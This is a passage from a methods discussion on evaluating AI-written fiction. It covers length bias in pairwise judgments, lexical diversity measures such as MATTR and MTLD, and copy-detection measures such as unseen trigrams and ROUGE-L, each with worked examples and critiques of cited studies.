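| Difference in length | Longer story won | Shorter story won | Pairs kept | Pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 words | 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
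| 101 to 200 words | 65 | 35 | 70 | 30 |
| More than 200 words | 75 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The longer story wins two thirds of the time before pruning and exactly half the time afterwards. Balancing each bucket matters because an overall balance could hide opposite patterns, with longer stories winning when the length gap is large and shorter ones winning when it is small. Pruning removes a third of the data. In the Reddit pairs, where the longer story won 65.25% of the time, complete balance would require removing at least 30.5% of them.

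Pruning can also remove real differences in quality. Suppose system A writes fuller scenes than system B, so its story is longer in all 20 comparisons, and annotators prefer it in 15 of them because the scenes are better. To make longer and shorter stories win equally often, the researchers would keep only five of A's 15 wins, along with its five losses. A's win rate would fall from 75% to 50%, whatever the reason for its lead, because A's story is always the longer one. Pruning is therefore unsuitable for comparing two systems when one usually writes more.

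Pruning pairs to balance their lengths is more useful for training or testing an automatic judge, which might otherwise learn to choose the longer text. Fein and colleagues trained a small model on 1.03 million pairs without balancing the lengths, and its accuracy levelled off at 70%. The same model did better when trained on the 43,827 pairs in their final training set. They tested both versions on pairs balanced for length, where choosing the longer story couldn't help, so the result shows that pruning made the judge less dependent on length, but not that it predicts readers' choices better when lengths vary freely. Pruning also doesn't always remove length bias, which remained in one of the datasets in *A Long Way to Go* after balancing.

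### Rewriting a story to change its length

Researchers can test whether length itself affects their annotators by making a longer or shorter version of the same story. *JudgmentBench*, a legal study, did something close to this by reversing which text was longer. A study of fiction could go further and prepare a short and a long version of each system's story. Annotators would then compare each version of one system's story with each version of the other's, which makes four pairings. The table gives invented win rates for system A.

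| | B's short version | B's long version |
|---|---|---|
| A's short version | 58% | 50% |
| A's long version | 70% | 62% |

When the lengths match, A wins 58% or 62% of the time, an average of 60%, so length can't explain this lead. When only A's story is long, its win rate is 70%, and when only B's is long, it is 50%. Half of that 20-point difference, or 10 points, is the effect of having the longer version. Averaging 70% and 50% also gives 60%, so the simple model used for the legal texts would have predicted the equal-length result correctly here. Testing all four combinations lets researchers check that prediction.

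With this design, twenty prompts need 80 judgments. If each takes half an hour, as in the next-chapter study, annotation takes 40 hours instead of ten. No annotator should see two versions of the same story, because they would already know the story on the second reading.

The larger difficulty is that a rewrite always changes more than the length. A writer could lengthen the lighthouse keeper's story by restating what he feels, by describing the lamp room, or by adding a scene in which he begins a reply to his daughter. Only the first is close to pure padding, so only a preference for that version would be fairly good evidence of length bias.

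The instructions given to a model often determine whether changing a text's length also changes its content. To get longer answers, Hu and colleagues told a model to "cover all relevant aspects thoroughly", which is an instruction to add content as well as words. Similarly, a model told to cut a third of a story may drop a minor character or turn a conversation into a summary.

Small edits are safer than rewriting the story. Russell and colleagues edited 278 AI-written stories passage by passage, replacing clichés, redundant exposition and overwrought prose. They then ran a classifier that distinguishes AI-written from human stories by features such as plot, character and the order of events. It scored 95.5 out of 100 on the original stories and 93.9 on the edited ones. This suggests that the edits left the stories' structure largely intact, although the score doesn't measure whether readers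 would notice a difference. To shorten a story this way, an editor could delete redundant sentences and keep every event.

A study also needs to separate the effect of length from the effect of rewriting. A model that expands a story may also improve clumsy sentences, and annotators may prefer the result for that reason. One safeguard is to have the same model rewrite the story at its original length, and to compare the expanded version with that rewrite. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study could then list the events in each version to check that they match.

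Like rewriting, training a system to write less can change more than length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot model to earn high scores from an automatic judge, subtracting a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. Training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. A story-writing system trained to be brief might likewise change in unintended ways, and the study would then be comparing a different system.

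### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the researchers want to know. To find out which system people would rather use, it is best to give both systems the same ordinary prompt and show readers the first story each one produces, whatever its length. Length is part of what a user receives, so removing differences in length would make the comparison less realistic. This comparison measures preference between complete products, so the researchers can't credit the result to better storytelling without further tests.

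If the question is which system writes better within a fixed space, such as a magazine's 500-word slot, it is appropriate to request a length and accept only stories within a narrow band around it. How often each system misses the band is then also a result, because a system that fits the slot on one attempt in ten is a poor choice for the magazine, even if annotators love the one story that fits.

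Some systems are built to write long stories, and forcing them to be brief would defeat their purpose. *STORYTELLER* (2025) describes one that uses GPT-4o to plan and write a story in stages. Its stories averaged 7,594 words, against 1,076 for GPT-4o alone, and its average win rate in a human evaluation was 84.33%. The sevenfold difference in length makes a win over plain GPT-4o hard to interpret. The study also included DOC v2, another planning system that uses GPT-4o, and its stories averaged 7,323 words. When GPT-4o judged each system's stories against those of plain GPT-4o, *STORYTELLER* scored 89.4 overall and DOC v2 scored 50.9. These scores come from a model rather than people, but such a large difference between two systems with stories of nearly equal length is unlikely to be due to length. Including a second system that naturally writes stories of similar length can therefore be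 better than altering the stories.

Gurung and Lapata wanted to know whether a better plan leads to a better chapter. A good plan might well call for an extra scene, so strictly matching chapter lengths could have hidden some of the benefit. Their wide length limits allowed that benefit to appear but also left room for padding, so their conclusion depends on measurements taken after the chapters were written.

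## Measuring vocabulary variety, and whether readers reward it

The simplest measurements of a finished chapter are its word count and its unique-word share, the number of different words divided by the total. Gurung and Lapata reported both for every system in the next-chapter study. The share is easy to misread because it depends on which words the counting program treats as different, and because it falls as a text gets longer, even if the writing stays equally varied.

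### What counts as a different word

Take a 20-word passage about the lighthouse keeper: "The keeper lit the lamp. The lamp lit the stairs, and the keeper slowly climbed one stair at a time." Its unique-word share can be anything from 60% to 75%, depending on how the program counts:

| Counting method | Different words | Unique-word share |
|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces, keep capitals and punctuation | 15 | 75% |
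| Remove punctuation, keep capitals | 14 | 70% |
| Remove punctuation, ignore capitals | 13 | 65% |
| Also treat forms of the same word as one | 12 | 60% |

A program that only splits the text at spaces counts "lamp." and "lamp" as different words, and also "The" and "the". This raises the share of distinct words most in texts with short sentences and a lot of dialogue, where more words begin with a capital or stand next to a punctuation mark. A system that writes more dialogue could then appear to have a richer vocabulary. Ignoring capitals also has a small drawback. In *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, one of the four test novels, the names of the characters Rose, Fern and Holly would be counted as the same words as the plants.

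Word counts involve similar choices. A program may count "lamp-room" as one word or two, and it may count two words joined by a dash as one. These choices matter little if the same program processes every text, but they matter more when readers compare studies, because a definition such as Gurung and Lapata's "percentage of unique words within a chapter" fits every row of the table.

### Why the share falls with length

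A story's first sentence consists almost entirely of words that have not yet appeared. By the tenth page, most sentences reuse "the", "and", the characters' names and the ordinary verbs, so new words arrive more slowly. A common approximation is that vocabulary grows as a power of length. If a text has N words, then

different words = k × N<sup>b</sup>

where k and b are constants and b is below 1. Dividing by N gives the unique-word share, k × N<sup>b−1</sup>. For two texts with the same constants, k cancels out:

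share of second / share of first = (length of second / length of first)<sup>b−1</sup>

If the exponent b is 0.6, doubling a text's length multiplies its share of different words by 2<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 0.76. A share of 40% would drop to about 30%, even though the number of different words would rise by about 52%.

In the next-chapter study, Base's chapters averaged 1,486.5 words and had a unique-word share of 32.7%. The formula uses these two figures to predict the share for a system that writes with equal variety at a different length. The table gives predictions for exponents of 0.5 and 0.6, which are assumptions chosen from a range often quoted for English text, not values from the study. Gurung and Lapata repeated the experiment on smaller models, with about three billion parameters ("3B") instead of seven, and the table includes these too. The predictions for these models start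 from the 3B Base system, which averaged 1,383.1 words with a share of 35.6%.

| System | Average words | Predicted share (exponent 0.5) | Predicted share (exponent 0.6) | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Base-Reasoning | 1,568.0 | 31.8% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| 7B RL-Trained | 1,479.5 | 32.8% | 32.8% | 33.2% |
| 7B SFT | 1,278.1 | 35.3% | 34.7% | 23.7% |
| 3B Base-Reasoning | 1,441.2 | 34.9% | 35.0% | 34.1% |
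| 3B RL-Trained | 1,353.2 | 36.0% | 35.9% | 34.9% |
| 3B SFT | 1,149.3 | 39.1% | 38.3% | 25.3% |

The 7B Base-Reasoning system has a slightly lower share of different words than Base, but its chapters are longer, and under these assumptions length alone would explain nearly all of the gap. Multiplying the averages suggests that its chapters contain about 499 different words each, slightly more than the 486 or so for Base.

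Correcting for length widens the gap between SFT and Base. SFT's chapters are shorter, so its share should be around 35%, higher than Base's, but the reported share is 23.7%, about 11 points lower than expected. SFT's repetition would lower its share, because a repeated line adds to the total word count without adding any new words. With the 3B models, length explains less than half of Base-Reasoning's lower share and none of RL-Trained's, because RL-Trained's chapters were shorter than Base's.

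How much length explains also depends on the exponent. Huot and colleagues compared stories that the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote in one go with stories it planned and wrote in separate stages. The stories written in one go averaged 1,207 words with a unique-word share of 44.57%, while those written in stages averaged 3,034 words with a share of 35.05%. Starting from the shorter stories, an exponent of 0.6 predicts a share of 30.8% for the longer ones, but matching the actual share takes an exponent of about 0.74. If that exponent held for the next-chapter study, the predicted share for 7B Base-Reasoning would be 32.2%, and length would explain only about half of the 0.9-point difference from Base.

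The exponent of 0.74 is also uncertain, because writing in stages may have changed the vocabulary as well as the length. A better way to estimate it is to count the different words in the first 250, 500 and 1,000 words of each chapter and fit a curve to those counts. The approximation describes individual texts, so applying it to a system's average length and average share adds another small error.

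Researchers who ignore length can mistake a preference for longer stories for a dislike of varied vocabulary. If two writers use equally varied vocabulary and annotators choose the longer story in 60 of 100 pairs, the story with the lower unique-word share will also win about 60 times, because the longer story usually has the lower share. Someone looking only at the share would conclude that annotators prefer less varied vocabulary.

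The most direct remedy is to calculate the share over the same number of words in every text, such as the first 800 words of each chapter. This needs no exponent, but it ignores everything after the cut-off. Openings may also use more varied vocabulary than the rest because they introduce people and places.

### MATTR

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) applies the same idea to the whole text. "Type-token ratio" is another name for the unique-word share. The program calculates this share for a window of fixed size, then moves the window forward one word at a time, recalculating the share at each step until it reaches the end of the text. MATTR is the average of these shares. According to *MATTR User Manual* (Covington, 2007), the result is "independent of text length and makes no statistical assumptions".

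The keeper passage has 20 words, so a ten-word window fits in 11 positions. The first window runs from "The keeper" to "the stairs". If we ignore capitals and punctuation, it contains five different words ("the", "keeper", "lit", "lamp" and "stairs"), so its share of different words is 0.5. The second window drops the first "the" and adds "and", which makes six different words, or 0.6. The 11 windows contain 5, 6, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 and 10 different words. Their shares average 0.76, which is the passage's MATTR.

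A real study would use a larger window. The function *compute_mattr* in quanteda.textstats (2024), a package for the statistical language R, uses a 100-word window by default and accepts any size up to the length of the text. If the window is as long as the text, there is only one window, so MATTR equals the ordinary unique-word share and depends on length again. Smaller windows usually give higher values, so MATTR figures are comparable only if they use the same window size.

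The fixed window makes MATTR robust to length, but it also hides repetition over longer distances. In the keeper passage, "keeper" is the second word and the thirteenth. No ten-word window contains both, so the repetition doesn't lower any window's share. If a system writes 1,000 words and then repeats all of them, the unique-word share falls by half. Annotators would notice the repetition immediately, but MATTR with a 100-word window barely changes, because only the 99 windows that span the join are new.

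MATTR also gives less weight to the beginning and end of a text. The first word appears in only one window, while most words appear in 100. This hardly matters in a 1,500-word chapter, but in a 150-word story the opening and the final line would count for much less than the middle.

### MTLD

The measure of textual lexical diversity, or MTLD, fixes the share of unique words instead of the window length, and measures how many words it takes, on average, for the text to fall below that share. The program reads from the first word and updates the share after every word. When the share falls below 0.72, the program records the stretch as one factor and restarts the count from the next word. MTLD is the number of words in the text divided by the number of factors, so a higher value means a more varied text.

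In the keeper passage, the share is 4/5, or 0.80, after "The keeper lit the lamp". The next word is another "the", which brings the share down to 4/6, or 0.67. That completes the first factor after six words. The remaining 14 words contain 13 different ones, so their share is 0.93 and never reaches the threshold. The program counts them as a partial factor, according to how far the share has fallen from 1 towards 0.72:

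(1 − 0.93) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.26 of a factor, using the exact share of 13/14

The passage therefore has 1.26 factors, which gives a forward value of 20 divided by 1.26, or about 15.9. The program then repeats the procedure from the last word to the first. In that direction, the share stays above 0.72 until the nineteenth word, which gives one factor and a value of 20. The final MTLD is the average of the two values, about 18.

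The gap between 15.9 and 20 for the same 20 words shows how unstable MTLD is for short texts. In the backward reading, the share of distinct words after 18 words was 13/18, or 0.722, just above the threshold. One more repeated word earlier in that stretch would have ended the factor sooner and changed the result. A long chapter contains many factors, so these chance effects tend to average out. If a very short text repeats no words, it has no factors to divide by, so MTLD has no finite value.

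Like MATTR, MTLD has trouble detecting distant repetition, because it restarts its count of distinct words after every factor. Repeating a scene word for word three pages later would barely change the score. For systems that tend to repeat themselves, such as SFT, researchers should therefore also report the share of unique words over an equal number of words.

The researchers who designed MTLD compared it with other indices on two collections of text and found that only MTLD didn't vary with length. According to *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (2025), several recent studies recommend MATTR as the only length-insensitive index that can compare texts of different sizes, although researchers had already proposed another such index in the 1960s. For stories of similar length, the choice between MTLD and MATTR probably matters less than reporting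 the settings, since a different window, threshold or rule for capitals changes the scores.

### What none of these measures capture

All these measures depend only on where words repeat. Replacing each different word in a story with its own number wouldn't change the results. "The keeper lit the lamp" and "The man used the thing" have the same unique-word share, four out of five. The measures therefore don't distinguish rare words from common ones, or precise words from vague ones. Measuring rarity requires outside information, such as a list of how often each word occurs in English.

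These measures don't capture imagery either. A striking comparison can use only common words, and muddled metaphors can still produce a very high MTLD. Deliberate repetition lowers the scores even when it improves the story. If the keeper's thoughts keep returning to "the letter", the repeated phrase may convey his dread of opening it. Using "the missive", "the envelope" and "the correspondence" instead would raise all three measures and probably weaken the scene.

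Much of the research on these measures concerns people learning a language, for whom a wider vocabulary is often a sign of greater ability. A language model already has a far larger vocabulary than any story needs, so whether readers prefer stories with more varied words is a separate question. The answer may depend on the reader.

### Lay and expert readers

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, asked why people preferred AI-written fiction to human-written fiction in some earlier studies but strongly preferred the human-written fiction in others. The researchers suspected that the readers valued different things. They combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers in total.

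| Texts | AI-written | Human-written | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses of about 80 words, by a small language model and ordinary writers | 61 | 61 | 68 business students |
| Stories from one-sentence prompts | 960 | 96 | 10 crowdworkers |
| A comic fight between a man and a pterodactyl, all from one prompt | 60 | 5 | 10 creative writing students |
| Stories from the plots of *New Yorker* fiction, with the originals | 36 | 12 | 7 critics and writers |
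| Film synopses of about 600 words, by GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron | 120 | 60 | 6 critics |

The business students favoured the AI text in 57.59% of comparisons. The creative writing students did so in 22.95%, Pron's critics in 13.12% and the readers of the *New Yorker* stories in 2.16%.

A program calculated 17 features for each text, including MTLD, average sentence length, how deeply clauses nest, how positive the mood is and how much it varies, how many themes the text covers, and how well neighbouring sentences fit together. The researchers then built a separate statistical model of each reader's taste.

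Most readers had given scores instead of choosing between two stories, so the researchers had to construct the comparisons. They added up each reader's scores for a text, or counted the "yes" answers if the questions were yes-or-no. For each pair of texts that a reader had scored, they subtracted one text's features from the other's and recorded which text had the higher total, discarding ties.

The researchers trained a random forest for each reader on these differences. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which predicts the preferred text through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first text's sentences are at least three words longer than the second's. The forest's prediction is the one most trees make. The forests predicted readers' preferences better than a simpler model that added up the weighted features, which suggests that the effect of one feature depends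 on the others.

A forest also gives each feature an importance, which measures how much the questions about that feature help separate the comparisons that the first text won from those it lost. The improvements from these questions are added up within each tree, then averaged over the trees. Each reader therefore had a list of 17 importances, and the researchers used a clustering program to sort the readers into two groups, so that readers in the same group had similar lists.

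Most of the business students and crowdworkers fell into the first group, whose forests relied more on MTLD, sentence length, clause nesting and a readability score based on long words. Most of the critics and professional writers fell into the second, whose forests relied more on the range of themes, variation in sentence length, variety of rhetorical devices and mood. The creative writing students were split between the two. The program had no information about anyone's expertise, so Marco and colleagues took the match between group and expertise as evidence that lay readers and experts have different priorities.

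However, the groups judged different datasets, and no reader judged texts from more than one. The business students read 80-word synopses, which have little room for several themes or a changing mood, and a forest can't rely much on a feature that barely varies. The readers also answered different questions. Two of the business students' five scores were for readability and understandability, and one of the crowdworkers' six was for complexity. Readability will naturally matter in a forest fitted to scores that partly measure it. Separating the readers' tastes from the effects of the texts and questions would require lay readers and experts to answer the same questions about the same stories.

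The constructed comparisons also differ from the pairwise judgments in a story study, where both texts answer the same prompt. Each business student read only one synopsis per title, so every comparison from that dataset paired synopses of different films. A student could have scored one higher because it had the better premise.

### Importance, direction and cause

A high importance for MTLD means that it helps predict a reader's choices, not that the reader likes varied vocabulary. Suppose one reader always prefers the text with the higher MTLD and another always prefers the text with the lower one. The sign of the difference in MTLD predicts every choice by either reader. MTLD would therefore be equally important in both readers' forests, and the clustering program would group these opposite readers together.

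To find the direction, Marco and colleagues compared the average features of the AI-written and human-written texts. The business students had leaned towards the AI synopses, which had the higher average MTLD, so the researchers concluded that lay readers favour lexically rich prose. But the averages were −239 for the AI synopses and −646 for the human ones. MTLD is a number of words divided by a number of factors, and neither can be negative, so the calculation went wrong. The paper treats the "less negative" figure as more diverse, but these values can't support any conclusion about vocabulary. The synopses were also short for MTLD, at 80 words.

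The other datasets don't show a consistent preference either. The crowdworkers rated human stories above those of every AI system, though the human stories had an average MTLD of 47.8 and those by GPT-2, the best-rated AI system, averaged 79.3. The experts almost always preferred the *New Yorker* originals, which averaged 93.3, lower than the stories by any of the three AI models (99.9 to 132.9). The critics preferred Pron's synopses, which were more varied than GPT-4's (111.0 against 99.5). These averages look plausible, but whatever caused the negative values may have distorted some of the positive ones too.

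Even correct values would not show that vocabulary caused the preferences. A writer with a wide vocabulary may also plot better and know more about the story's subject. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational, and that establishing a cause would take experiments that change one feature and hold the others constant. To test vocabulary, an editor could replace some of a story's repeated words with equally apt synonyms while keeping its length the same. Different annotators would then compare each version with the same rival story. Finding synonyms that don't also make the prose better or worse would be hard.

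Length could also have influenced the forests. Word count isn't one of the 17 features, but several of them increase with it. One measures how predictable the text is to a language model by adding up a value for every word piece, so a 1,000-word story scores about twice as much as an equally predictable 500-word story. Another counts the types of rhetorical device in a text, which also tends to rise with length because a longer text has more room for them. The average was 1.7 types in the human-written 80-word synopses and 10.5 in the *New Yorker* stories.

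Predictability was about equally important in both groups of readers. Marco and colleagues interpret this as a sign that readers in general value originality, but it could just as well mean that both groups responded to length. Dividing the total by the number of word pieces would have removed most of this ambiguity, and including word count as an eighteenth feature would have shown directly how much the forests relied on length.

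### Asking readers about the language

In the next-chapter study and in Huot and colleagues' study, people answered questions about "varied and rich" language, which come closer to asking about variety itself. The table shows the answers alongside the unique-word shares for the next-chapter systems other than SFT, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

| Comparison (first against second) | Unique-word share, first | Unique-word share, second | Language: first, second, no preference | Did the higher share win? |
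|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B RL-Trained against Base | 33.2% | 32.7% | 12, 3, 5 | Yes |
| 7B RL-Trained against Base-Reasoning | 33.2% | 31.8% | 10, 7, 3 | Yes |
| 7B Base-Reasoning against Base | 31.8% | 32.7% | 8, 4, 8 | No |
| 3B RL-Trained against Base | 34.9% | 35.6% | 7, 8, 5 | Yes |
| 3B RL-Trained against Base-Reasoning | 34.9% | 34.1% | 6, 8, 6 | No |
| 3B Base-Reasoning against Base | 34.1% | 35.6% | 10, 6, 4 | No |

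The system with the higher share of unique words won three of the six comparisons on language, which is what coin tosses would give on average. Annotators can clearly prefer one system's language even when the two shares are almost the same, since the largest lead, 12 to 3, came with the smallest difference in share, half a percentage point. But the table can't rule out a modest taste for variety, because the differences in share are small and annotators hardly agreed with one another on this question.

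SFT is the exception on variety, with a share nine points below Base's. It lost to Base on language by 13 to 7, which fits a preference for varied vocabulary. But SFT did better on language than on any other question in this comparison, losing by 18 to 1 on plot and 17 to 3 overall. If readers had objected mainly to its narrow vocabulary, language should have been among its worst results. One possible explanation is that SFT had learned to imitate published novels, so some of its sentences may have sounded literary even though it repeated them.

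Huot and colleagues' results give a stronger reason not to use the unadjusted share. Their annotators preferred stories written in stages to stories written in one go on every question, including language, although the staged stories had a lower unique-word share (about 35%, against about 44%). The staged stories also repeated more of their own three-word sequences, even though the language question asked annotators to consider whether a story avoided repetitive phrases. Length explains part of both differences, since the staged stories were about two and a half times as long. By the same arithmetic as before, they contained roughly twice as many different words, so annotators may have had good reason to find them richer.

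Stories by human writers had the highest share in that study, 50.35%, even though they were somewhat longer than the stories written in one go. Annotators preferred them to the AI stories on every question, which is again consistent with readers liking varied vocabulary. But the human writers' lead was smaller on language than on the other questions, so vocabulary is unlikely to be the main reason annotators preferred their stories.

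Annotators may also answer the language question according to how much they liked the whole story, calling the prose rich, for example, because the plot absorbed them. This would help explain why the staged stories won on every question. Overall preferences avoid this problem. In the psychological-depth study, they had no significant association with differences in MATTR or MTLD, though with only 60 pairs the study could have missed a weak one.

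Annotators' written explanations give a better idea of what they mean by rich language. One annotator in the next-chapter study preferred the language of an RL-Trained chapter to that of a Base-Reasoning chapter, citing the emotional depth of the dialogue and the phrase "turned into a knife". All four words are common, and any of these measures would normally count the phrase the same as "turned into a lane".

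## Measuring copied text with unseen trigrams and ROUGE-L

A chapter can have an ordinary length and a varied vocabulary and still contain little new writing. If a system pasted in a page from the novel's previous chapter, its word count would look normal, and its unique-word share might even rise, because a published novelist wrote that page. Copying could help a chapter with annotators by keeping names and past events right, which makes it look consistent. It could also hurt, because annotators who have just read the same sentences in the story information may find the chapter stale.

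Gurung and Lapata reported two measures of overlap with another text. Unseen trigrams are three-word phrases that do not appear in the other text, while ROUGE-L measures how many words match in the same order, even if other words come between them.

### Unseen trigrams

A trigram is any three consecutive words. Suppose the story information contains the sentence "The keeper opened the letter and lit the lamp", and a system writes "That night the keeper opened the letter by the lamp". The new sentence has ten words and therefore eight trigrams. Three of them also occur in the source: "the keeper opened", "keeper opened the" and "opened the letter". The other five, such as "letter by the", are unseen, so the share of unseen trigrams is 5/8, or 62.5%.

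In the next-chapter study, 77.8% of the trigrams in Base's chapters did not occur in the story information. The figures for Base-Reasoning (77.5%) and RL-Trained (77.2%) were almost the same, but SFT's was 53.8%. About 46% of SFT's trigrams therefore occurred in the story information, about twice the share for the other systems. The smaller 3B models showed the same pattern, with 56.0% unseen for SFT and between 82.5% and 83.3% for the rest.

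SFT's figure is hard to interpret because SFT repeats itself and the measure counts every occurrence of a trigram in a chapter. If SFT copied a sentence from the previous chapter and then repeated it twice, each repetition would count as more copying, while repeating a sentence of its own would raise the share of unseen trigrams. Counting each different trigram only once would separate copying from repetition.

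A seen trigram isn't always copied, either. Phrases such as "out of the" turn up in almost any long text, and a character's full name can be a trigram. Longer sources produce more of these chance matches. Huot and colleagues measured the opposite quantity, the share of a story's trigrams that also occur in the prompt, and found 0.34% for stories that a model wrote in one go. Their prompts averaged 113 tokens, while the prompts in the next-chapter study's test set averaged 7,018 and included a whole chapter of the novel. The gap between 0.34% and Base's 22.2% is therefore weak evidence of which model copies more.

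With a short prompt, the overlap percentage also depends on the story's length, because a longer story spreads the shared phrases over more words. Huot and colleagues' system wrote stories in stages that had an overlap of 0.22%, close to the 0.20% for human writers, and they concluded that such systems copied least. But 0.22% of a 3,034-word story is about seven trigrams, and 0.34% of a 1,207-word story is about four, so the staged stories shared slightly more phrases with the prompt.

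The program also doesn't check chapters against the plans that Base-Reasoning and RL-Trained write from. If a chapter repeated its plan word for word, those trigrams would count as unseen unless they also occurred in the story information.

### ROUGE-L

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004, as a family of scores for comparing automatic summaries with summaries by people. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the two sentences about the keeper, it is "the keeper opened the letter the lamp", which has seven words. If the new text has c words, the reference text has r words and the longest common subsequence has L words, then

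precision = L / c

recall = L / r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (c + r)

Precision is the share of the new text that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the new text reproduces. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. Here precision is 7/10, recall is 7/9 and F1 is 14/19, or about 0.74.

The table compares this sentence and three others with the same nine-word source, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

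| New sentence | Unseen trigrams | Longest common subsequence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That night the keeper opened the letter by the lamp. | 62.5% | 7 words | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| The old keeper opened her letter and then lit the big lamp. | 100% | 8 words | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| The keeper lit the lamp and opened the letter. | 71.4% | 5 words | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
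| The train left the station by the river. | 100% | 3 words | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The sentence about the old keeper follows the source closely, but its small changes break up every trigram. Light rewriting like this therefore counts as new text when measured by unseen trigrams, although ROUGE-L still reflects the overlap. The next sentence has the same words as the source but reverses the two events, which lowers ROUGE-L because the order no longer matches.

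The train sentence has nothing to do with the keeper. Its precision is 0.38 only because both sentences contain "the" three times. A longer reference makes this problem worse. If the source went on with "Then he sat by the window", the longest common subsequence would become "the the by the", and precision would rise to 0.50 with no more copying. Recall would fall to 4/15, because the reference now has 15 words. A reference of several thousand words contains so many common words that any English chapter will share a long series of them in the same order.

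Length can also distort F1. Huot and colleagues compared each system's stories with human-written stories for the same prompts. Stories written in one go scored 20.71 out of 100, and those written in stages scored 17.57. The researchers attributed the higher score to the stories written in one go deviating least from the human ones. If the scores are F1, the average lengths imply common subsequences of about 274 words for the stories written in one go and 393 for the staged ones, so the staged stories matched more of the human writing but scored lower because they were much longer.

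### Which text the chapters were compared with

The meaning of a ROUGE-L score depends on the reference text, which the next-chapter study describes in two ways. According to a table caption, the researchers calculated the scores against "gold standard, reference chapters", meaning the chapters the novelists wrote. But in the appendix, they interpret the higher precision of SFT and RL-Trained as a sign that these "pull more text directly from the Story-Information", which implies that the Story-Information was the reference.

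RL-Trained had a precision of 0.306, against 0.286 for Base. If the reference was the real next chapter, this would mean that RL-Trained's chapters were closer to the novelist's own, which was the aim of its training. If the reference was the story information, it would mean that RL-Trained reused more of what it had been given.

The scores themselves contain a clue, because precision and F1 together determine how long the reference was. Dividing the formula for F1 by the formula for precision gives 2c / (c + r), which rearranges to

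r = c × (2 × precision / F1 − 1)

Base's chapters averaged 1,486.5 words, with a precision of 0.286 and an F1 of 0.10. The reference would then have had 1,486.5 × (5.72 − 1) words, or about 7,000. The table shows the same calculation for all four 7B systems, with the range that rounding in the published scores allows.

| System | Precision | F1 | Implied reference length (words) | Range allowing for rounding |
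|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.286 | 0.10 | 7,000 | 6,600–7,500 |
| SFT | 0.308 | 0.09 | 7,500 | 7,000–8,000 |
| Base-Reasoning | 0.282 | 0.11 | 6,500 | 6,100–6,900 |
| RL-Trained | 0.306 | 0.11 | 6,800 | 6,400–7,200 |

The real chapters in the test set averaged 2,963 tokens, which is fewer than 2,963 words, and the researchers had excluded any chapter of more than 5,000 words. The prompts, which consist mostly of story information, averaged 7,018 tokens, or probably between 5,000 and 6,000 words, so they are a much closer match, though not an exact one.

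The calculation applies a formula for single chapters to averages, which could distort the result. A check based on the minimum chapter length avoids this problem. Given that minimum, the real chapter could be at most about twice as long as the generated one. F1 is two thirds of precision when the reference is twice as long as the generated chapter, and higher when the reference is shorter. If the reference was the real chapter, Base's average F1 should therefore have been at least 0.19, but it was 0.10.

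A separate set of scores supports the same conclusion. When the researchers calculated precision against the previous chapter alone, Base scored 0.207. Previous and next chapters have nearly the same average length, so a comparison with the real next chapter would probably have given a similar score. A score of 0.286 fits a longer reference that includes the previous chapter and other material.

Most likely, the appendix is right and the caption is wrong. This inference relies on rounded averages and on a length calculation that assumes precision and F1 used the same reference. Rerunning the program on the chapters would show which is correct.

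### What the chapters took from the story information

When the reference was the story information, RL-Trained's chapters shared a common subsequence of about 453 words with it, and Base's shared about 425. This difference of 28 words in a chapter of nearly 1,500 is statistically significant, but most of the extra matches are not copied phrases, since RL-Trained's chapters contained only about seven more seen trigrams than Base's. The difference disappears with the 3B models, where precision was 0.283 for RL-Trained and 0.284 for Base.

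SFT had the highest precision at both model sizes, but its chapters were also the shortest. A shorter chapter tends to have higher precision against the same long reference because it has fewer words to match. The unseen trigrams are better evidence that SFT borrowed more.

The next table gives precision for the 7B systems against each part of the story information. The lengths are averages over all 30 novels in the study, not only the four test novels.

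| Part of the story information | Average length (tokens) | Base | Base-Reasoning | SFT | RL-Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous chapter | 2,466 | 0.207 | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.214 |
| Character sheets | 2,073 | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Sketch of the overall plot | 787 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.117 | 0.115 |
| Summaries of earlier chapters | 676 | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Synopsis of the next chapter | 154 | 0.061 | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

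For every system, the longer parts have higher precision. A synopsis of 154 tokens can match at most about 10% of a 1,486-word chapter, even if the chapter includes every word of it. The higher precision for the previous chapter therefore doesn't show that the systems relied on it more than on the synopsis. The precisions in a column also can't be added, because one "the" in a chapter can match a "the" in each of the five parts.

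Comparing systems within a row is safer because the reference stays the same. RL-Trained scores 0.004 to 0.007 higher than Base in every row, so its extra matches don't come from any one part. SFT's lead over Base is largest for the previous chapter, at 0.022. The previous chapter is the only part in a novelist's prose, which SFT was trained to imitate, so SFT may have picked up its phrasing or copied from it directly.

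The researchers also scored the reasoning traces, the text in which the planning model works out its plan. They observed that the traces seemed to use the synopsis more heavily than the chapters did, but with the 7B models, the traces' precision is higher because they are shorter. For Base-Reasoning, precision against the synopsis was 0.114 for the traces and 0.056 for the chapters. The traces averaged 777 words and the chapters 1,568, so both matched about 88 words of the synopsis. The same calculation for RL-Trained gives about 96 words for each.

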